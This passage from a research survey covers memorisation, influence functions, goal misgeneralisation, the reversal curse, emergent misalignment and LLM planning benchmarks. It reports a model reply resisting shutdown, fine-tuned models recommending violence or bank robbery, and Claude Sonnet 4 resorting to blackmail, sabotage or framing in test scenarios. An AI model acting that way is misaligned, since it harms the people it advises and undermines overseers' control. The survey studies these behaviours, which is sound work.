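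This calculation applies a figure from much smaller networks. Morris and colleagues checked their capacity estimate indirectly on a full-size model, GPT-2 XL, by using it to predict how well a simple test could distinguish the model's training passages from unseen ones. On a scale where guessing scores 50, they predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 for three sizes of training set, and observed about 55, 71 and 96.

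Models trained on the researchers' largest text datasets reproduced training passages no more often than unseen ones. The researchers conclude that all the remaining matches came from generalisation. That conclusion holds for their data, from which they had carefully removed duplicates, but it does not apply to popular books, which probably appear on the web in many copies and excerpts. Gan and colleagues also describe evidence that models can piece together a memorised text from passages that only partly overlap, so removing exact copies may not be enough to prevent memorisation.

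A small average per token also leaves room for a model to store some texts in full. A novel of a million characters takes up about a megabyte uncompressed, and at 3.6 bits per parameter a 70-billion-parameter model could hold about 31 gigabytes. Storing the whole novel would use about one part in 30,000 of that. Recall could therefore still explain a model's answer to a particular question, even though the capacity limit means it cannot explain how the model handles its training data as a whole.

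### Removing what few texts use

If recall and reasoning rely on different weights, it should be possible to damage one and spare the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in different directions.

The loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights that store it spoil the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space, so when the loss is averaged over many texts, it is much flatter along directions that store individual passages than along directions that many texts share. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction on each of 1,000 texts, while in another direction it has a curvature of 50 on a single memorised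 passage and zero on the rest. The average curvatures are 1 and 0.05.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature for a weight matrix $W$ from the signals entering it and the gradients at its output. These two sets of statistics give input directions $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$, and output directions $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix is a sum of components built from pairs of these directions:

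$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

In three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B, they ranked the components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, kept the top ones that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
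| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The 16% figure is for historical quotations. Because these were not used to choose the settings for the edit, the figure is the best guide to how well the method works on other memorised text. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

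A test on images gives clearer evidence that flat directions hold memorised cases. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training pictures. The classifier returned the random label for 81.6% of those pictures before the edit and 3.5% after it. Its accuracy on their correct labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited network had evidently kept a general method that the memorised labels had been overriding.

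The edit's effect on factual recall was between its effects on recitation and logic, and seemed to depend on how common the fact was. The edit hardly affected common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%. This makes sense if the model uses the weights behind a well-known fact to process many texts, and those behind an obscure fact to process few.

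The fall in arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, compares the model's reliance on memory-like weights for arithmetic to people's use of memorised multiplication tables.

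The result shows that this model's arithmetic depends on weights that most texts use little, but not that the model had stored the sums. Average curvature reflects how widely the training text uses a component, not what the component does. If a language model contained a small circuit that added by rotating angles, like the one Nanda and colleagues found, it could lie in flat directions because few documents contain sums. Arithmetic also needs precision, so the edit may have disturbed a sound method just enough to change a digit. Merullo and colleagues accept that the flat directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure" instead of memorised answers.

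A more informative test would compare sums that appeared in the training data with equally hard ones that did not. If the model had stored individual sums, it should answer many more of the familiar ones correctly before the edit, and the edit should remove most of that advantage.

### From an answer back to its sources

Another approach is to ask which training documents made an answer more likely. Feldman and Zhang answered the same kind of question for pictures by retraining thousands of networks. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how much an added document would change the answer's probability:

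1. Training looks for parameters $\theta^*$ that make the average loss $J$ as small as possible. At that point the slope of $J$ is zero.
2. Giving a document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon L(z, \theta)$ to the loss, where $L$ is the loss on that document. One extra copy among $N$ documents corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$.
3. The document pulls the parameters towards values that predict it better, and the curvature of $J$ resists. If $H$ is the matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, the two balance when the parameters have moved by $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$.
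4. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the answer. Multiplying the movement by the slope of $f$ gives the document's effect on the answer:

$$\Delta f \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Suppose a model has one parameter and 100 training documents, and its average loss is $(\theta - 2)^2$, so training ends at $\theta = 2$. We add a document whose loss is $(\theta - 5)^2$. At $\theta = 2$ the curvature of the average loss is 2 and the slope of the new document's loss is $-6$, so we estimate that $\theta$ moves by $0.01 \times 6/2 = 0.03$. The exact movement, found by minimising the new total loss, is 0.0297. If the answer's log-probability rises by 4 for each unit of $\theta$, adding the document raises the log-probability by about 0.12, which makes the answer about 13% more likely.

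$H$ is far too large to write down for a model with billions of parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated it with a method closely related to the one Merullo and colleagues later used for curvature. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

They found that the influence on each answer was spread across many documents. For the questions they tested on a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of text sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. They plotted the highest scores for eight questions, and no sequence scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1.

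The influential texts also changed with model size. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a story in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay and another about a man trying to survive in a desert. The larger model seemed to draw on texts with a similar theme even when they shared few words with the reply.

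Despite this abstraction, a training text had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. Reversing their order reduced its influence to almost nothing, so a text that links two things in one direction may not help the model link them in the other.

Grosse and colleagues infer from the stories that the assistant's role-playing came from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. This is plausible, but influence scores cannot establish it, because they estimate which texts made an answer more likely, not how the model arrived at it.

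### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with simple mathematics in two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 that required reasoning, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

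For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they contained the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. This was clearest for slope questions, which all require the formula $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$ but use different numbers. Ruis and colleagues examined the 100 most influential documents for each slope question. At least one of them gave this method in mathematics or code for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents.

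The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so the answers might have been in documents outside it. This is unlikely to explain the result for arithmetic, because Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked too low to be among the most influential. It is a more plausible explanation for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps. Even so, the consistent appearance of the slope formula is good evidence that the models had learned a method and applied it to new numbers.

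Individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But with the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents.

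Their results support a limited kind of generalisation. The models could apply a familiar procedure to new numbers, but the study did not test whether they could devise a procedure that no document described. It also used only tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate.

Researchers have also looked for recall by counting phrases. Tiwari and colleagues describe a 2025 measure called distributional memorisation, which correlates the probabilities of a model's outputs with how often related phrases occur in its training data. A strong correlation suggests that the model follows the statistics of its training text, but it cannot distinguish stored answers from a general skill that improved with practice. Counting phrases is also impractical for the huge datasets used to train current commercial models. Ruis and colleagues cite several studies in which models reasoned better on problems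 that resembled common training problems, which could also reflect either stored answers or a practised skill.

More fundamentally, influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly. The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but large networks have many equally good solutions and training usually stops before reaching one. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat their scores as estimates of a small, local change near the trained parameters. They expect such estimates to miss larger reorganisations, such as the formation of a new circuit. If a document helped a model discover a rule early in training, the document's score at the end might not reflect this.

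The scores can still be useful for ranking documents. When Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But both studies calculated influence through only some of each model's layers and treated its attention as fixed. They also traced answers only to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out the later training that turns it into an assistant. Grosse and colleagues say their results concern how a response became part of a model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

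## From 2021: trained goals and dispositions that spread too far or not far enough

Developers train language models to have dispositions, such as honesty, that should hold in situations nobody wrote examples for. A skill can carry over to a new situation even when the intended disposition doesn't, and the system may then use that skill for the wrong purpose.

### Running past the coin

Earlier work used the game CoinRun to test whether agents can play unseen levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it to test what the agents aim for. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

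Training could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", just as small sums cannot distinguish plus from quus. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skill in a new environment but scores badly, apparently because it pursues a different goal. If the agents had lost their skill instead, they would have died or got stuck.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure. The agent in a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of those coins probably lay on the agent's route.

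The agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the critic and the part of the system that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. All these agents had trained on varied levels, but the variety helped only when it separated the intended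 goal from its substitute.

An agent that runs right may have a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues test for this by comparing how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following fixed responses. In a small grid world, they put the probability of pursuing a goal above 99.9% for a policy that went to the goal's old position, and at about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when started elsewhere. The method can distinguish a wrong goal from a memorised route, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

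### Facts that run one way

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. Models can generalise surprisingly little from it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact 30 ways, always with the name and description in the same order, then asked about it in both orders.

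| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Given a description that had followed a name in training, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training the model on other facts in both orders did not help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact in its prompt, so the failure concerns how a model uses facts stored in its weights.

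Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first direction, and most such pairs probably appear on the web far more often in one order than in the other.

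The likely cause of the reversal curse is the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-word training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B from A but not A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved reversal by also training on text with its word order reversed. But training in both directions is not enough to prevent the curse. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found it in diffusion language models, which are trained this way.

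Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what such remedies change inside a model. Ordinary next-word training still gave nearly 0% accuracy on reversed facts. When they also hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them, Gemma-3 4B reached 45.0% on the invented celebrities. If they never hid the name that was the correct test answer, accuracy fell back to zero.

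The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear probe found no common step from one to the other, though it could miss a more complicated link. The model seems to have stored two separate entries, like a lookup table that holds both 23 + 31 and 31 + 23. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding regularising examples to the training data is enough to fix the problem in ordinary left-to-right models. In practice, a system that can look up a fact avoids the problem, because the fact is then in its prompt.

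### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with human values or with the intentions of a model's developers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most informative control, in which they presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect largely disappeared, so the insecure code cannot have caused it by itself.

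In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. When a user needed money, one model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

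The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

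A rise from 20% to 60% therefore counts as 0.5. The average over behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. These averages had no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

Both extreme results are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. For Qwen3.8, the fine-tuning method could adjust attention in only 16 of the 64 layers, so the model may be less robust than it looks.

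Most studies reuse eight questions from the original work. On these questions, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 0% of the time on average, compared with 18% for those trained on incorrect financial advice. Training on insecure code, the best-known example of emergent misalignment, therefore does not cause it in every model. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can also suppress the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models fine-tuned on such a mixture was significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

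### A change of persona, or nearness to the data

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays. Bad advice given without a good reason suggests a careless or malicious author, so training on it shifts the model towards such a character, which affects all its answers. This would explain the result of the security-course control, because a teacher has an innocent reason to write insecure code.

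Wang and colleagues found support for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to web texts about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero.

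Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far its internal activity on a test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is probably inflated, because they averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best.

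They also found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment when written as code instead of advice. When they took the "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all such models.

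Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. They told models to act evil and found almost no correlation between distance and the harm in the answers (−0.08 on average). But this average combines strong opposite trends, from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another. The first model's correlation is almost the same as that of its fine-tuned version. The two accounts are also compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

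### Measuring how far a disposition reaches

We can measure reach as a curve using a distance like the one Li and colleagues used. We fine-tune one copy of a model on bad answers and a control copy on good answers to the same prompts, then test both on groups of prompts at increasing distance from the training prompts. The table gives invented results for a model fine-tuned on bad car advice, with 200 answers per group.

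| Test prompts (invented example) | Distance | Harmful answers, bad-advice model | Harmful answers, control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions about cars | 0.1 | 90% | 2% | 88 points |
| Boiler repairs | 0.3 | 48% | 2% | 46 points |
| Ways to make money | 0.5 | 20% | 3% | 17 points |
| Opinions about people | 0.7 | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
| Correcting grammar | 0.9 | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

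The difference falls to half its starting value at a distance of about 0.31 and reaches zero by 0.9. A tester would call the effect narrow after asking only about cars and grammar, but broad after asking about boilers and money.

The difference for opinions about people comes from 18 harmful answers against 2. If the answers are independent, its standard error is about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the 200 answers are 25 replies to each of eight questions, they are not independent, and the result is much less certain.

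The way a study treats incoherent answers also affects the rate of harmful answers it reports. Suppose 80 of the bad-advice model's 200 answers about people make no sense. If we leave them out, as many studies do, the same 18 harmful answers are 15% of the remaining answers instead of 9% of all 200. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by up to 26.5 percentage points.

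They also tested whether the usual eight questions are enough. Ranking the fine-tuned models by their rate on those questions gave an order fairly close to ranking them by overall change, with a correlation of 0.84. But 68% of pairs of models with identical rates differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

Results also depend on the choice of judge, which in most studies is a language model that scores the answers. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with a human's on 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) calls for more varied data and stricter experimental design across this field.

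### Effects that fade, or seem to

Narrow fine-tuning is often easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training on 200 harmless examples. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* finds that, in a small model, sharp curvature of the loss helps later training erase what fine-tuning taught. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment may partly be an artefact. In its experiments, both the onset of misalignment and recovery from it depended on seemingly minor properties of the data.

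Tests can also miss misalignment that remains in a model after further training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments where later harmless fine-tuning, or diluting the bad data, hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the training data. In the invented example, the rates for money and opinions would drop to zero while the rate for cars stayed high. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar case, where standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Showing that further training has removed misalignment therefore requires testing the model on prompts that resemble the original data as well as prompts that don't.

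### How far good training reaches

The same questions apply to training meant to make models behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

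They also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These were much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. The model also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the experiments, and it suggests that training on scenarios close to a test can improve a model's score much more than its disposition.

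OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports that the effects of training spread less far. Between pretraining and reasoning training, one model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. The first did better on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The two behaved mostly alike in conversation, and their average scores on agent tasks did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

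Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. Their documents explained the reasons for good behaviour at length, and their later training rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI left out safety training. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

Good behaviour can also spread from one field to others, as bad advice does. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The trained model beat another with the same amount of training on 44 of 53 evaluations. Training only on health conversations also reduced deception and other misbehaviour elsewhere. The trained model also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but the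 comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the choice of traits may not explain the difference.

A model's earlier training also affects how far new training spreads. Researchers at Anthropic trained each model on documents describing a different set of values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. Each model extended those preferences to art, transport and politics according to the values in its documents.

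Developers would like to predict such spread before training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 49 values separately and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor (0.45). The best possible score for a measure of this kind was about 0.89, so even the better method misses much of the pattern.

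## From 2022: do learned systems plan or recall?

An agent that reaches its goal may have planned its actions, or it may be repeating good moves stored in training. Planning means choosing an action by representing and comparing the future states that each option would lead to. A large enough table of good moves makes the same choices as a planner in every case it covers, so success in those cases doesn't show whether the agent is planning or recalling.

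### Tables, rules and planners

In Blocksworld, an old test problem in AI, the solver must rearrange stacks of labelled blocks into a goal arrangement, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Five blocks can form 501 arrangements, so a table with one good move for each of the 251,001 pairs of current and goal arrangements would solve every five-block problem. Twenty blocks can form about $3 \times 10^{20}$ arrangements, and no computer could store a table for all of those.

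Success on large new problems is therefore strong evidence against a lookup table, but it does not show that the system plans. One short rule solves every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. A system that follows this rule generalises perfectly without comparing the outcomes of different moves.

Researchers can measure how far a system's behaviour extends beyond stored cases by testing it on renamed or unfamiliar problems. To show planning in the strict sense, they also have to find representations of future states inside the system and show that altering them changes its choices.

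### Blocksworld under other names

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used set of planning tests for language models. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose solutions take 2 to 16 steps. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules and problems but replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. Another version replaces them with random strings. The names make no difference to a conventional planning program because it uses only the formal structure.

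They made a large difference to early language models. The table combines results from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). All the models answered without a worked example.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | Not reported |
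| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | Not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. None of the earlier models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, even with a worked example. GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the problems when Valmeekam and colleagues told it what each misleading word stood for, so translation was not the main obstacle.

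*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that was trained specifically to plan and did no better. It learned from ordinary Blocksworld and scored 0% once the names changed. It tended to ignore the new names and write actions from the original puzzle, as we would expect if its method depended on particular words.

The reasoning models were clearly different, and not only on problems about blocks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94% of problems about delivering packages, and 52% after the names in them were replaced with newly generated random ones. Recall of familiar problems cannot easily explain the success with random names, but a model that used only the formal structure would not have lost nearly half its score.

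Longer problems were also harder for o1-preview, which solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names, all needing at least 20 steps. A constant error rate per step would not explain so large a fall from the 97.8% it scored on the original test. Even if every problem in that test had taken only two steps, the same error rate would give about 64% success on forty-step plans. More blocks make each step harder to choose, and Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had limited how much the preview model could write per problem.

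They also changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly called 27 of these impossible, but for 54 it gave a full plan, which had to be wrong. A system that checked the result of its plan should have noticed that it did not reach the goal.

Kambhampati calls what the earlier models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they assemble an answer from patterns in the training data that roughly fit the question. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), he extended this to reasoning models as a working hypothesis. On his account, the written reasoning adds text to the model's input that makes a suitable pattern more likely to come out, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory, rather than recording a process of thought. Training that rewards correct programs and proofs then gives the model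 more examples of what successful steps look like.

This hypothesis fits the scores up to 2024 well. But "approximate" can describe almost any success, because a general method is also a pattern in the training data. The hypothesis is informative only if it predicts failures, and the natural prediction is that models should keep failing when the names are unfamiliar or the problems are long.

### The Illusion of Thinking

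Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the effect of length more systematically in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. One was Blocksworld. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two groups of $n$ pieces, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

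Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 attempted puzzles of increasing size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell gradually as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of problems with eight disks and almost none with nine.

Three other results seemed to be evidence against the models using a general method. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing problems because these are rare on the web. Models also wrote less reasoning as problems neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although the output limit allowed more. And when the prompt supplied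 the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, accuracy hardly improved.

Lawsen (2025) immediately replied to the study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One criticism was clearly correct, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the original study had scored models as failing these impossible problems. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from the revised version and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

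Lawsen's other criticism concerned the length of the answers. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so an $n$-disk solution needs about $10(2^n - 1)$. Twelve disks need some 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Claude could produce. But the models' accuracy collapsed at well below thirteen disks, as Lawsen accepts. Lawsen attributes this to the models ending their answers early, and some outputs did include a note that the pattern continued. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the simulator also found wrong moves early on. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

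When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in most of a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but a system that worked purely by recall would produce the same program, because it appears in many textbooks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for only a few moves at a time removed the limit on length, but the model still failed at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. It did much better on solvable River Crossing problems, reliably transporting 100 pairs with a boat for four. That task is simple despite its size, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings. The model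 had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple repetition works and only a few sequences of crossings succeed.

Much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi may come from small errors that add up, as they may in long multiplication. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 53% of six-disk problems, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The drop looks sudden only because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order so that the models could not recite a memorised list. Accuracy fell as expected if errors accumulate.

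A constant error rate doesn't explain every result, since Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but got through more than 100 moves with ten. It still explains the results better than a complete absence of reasoning does. *The Illusion of Thinking* shows that reasoning models in early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures. It is weaker evidence about whether they could plan, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule.

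### Scores in 2026

Newer models have largely overturned the claim that language models fail at planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 newly generated problems in each of eight domains, such as running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and pushing boxes. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked the plans. The study now includes models from 2026, and the table shows how many of the 360 problems each model solved.

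| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor, while the language models used far more computing power. When the names in the problems were replaced with meaningless ones, Gemini's score fell by less than 6%.

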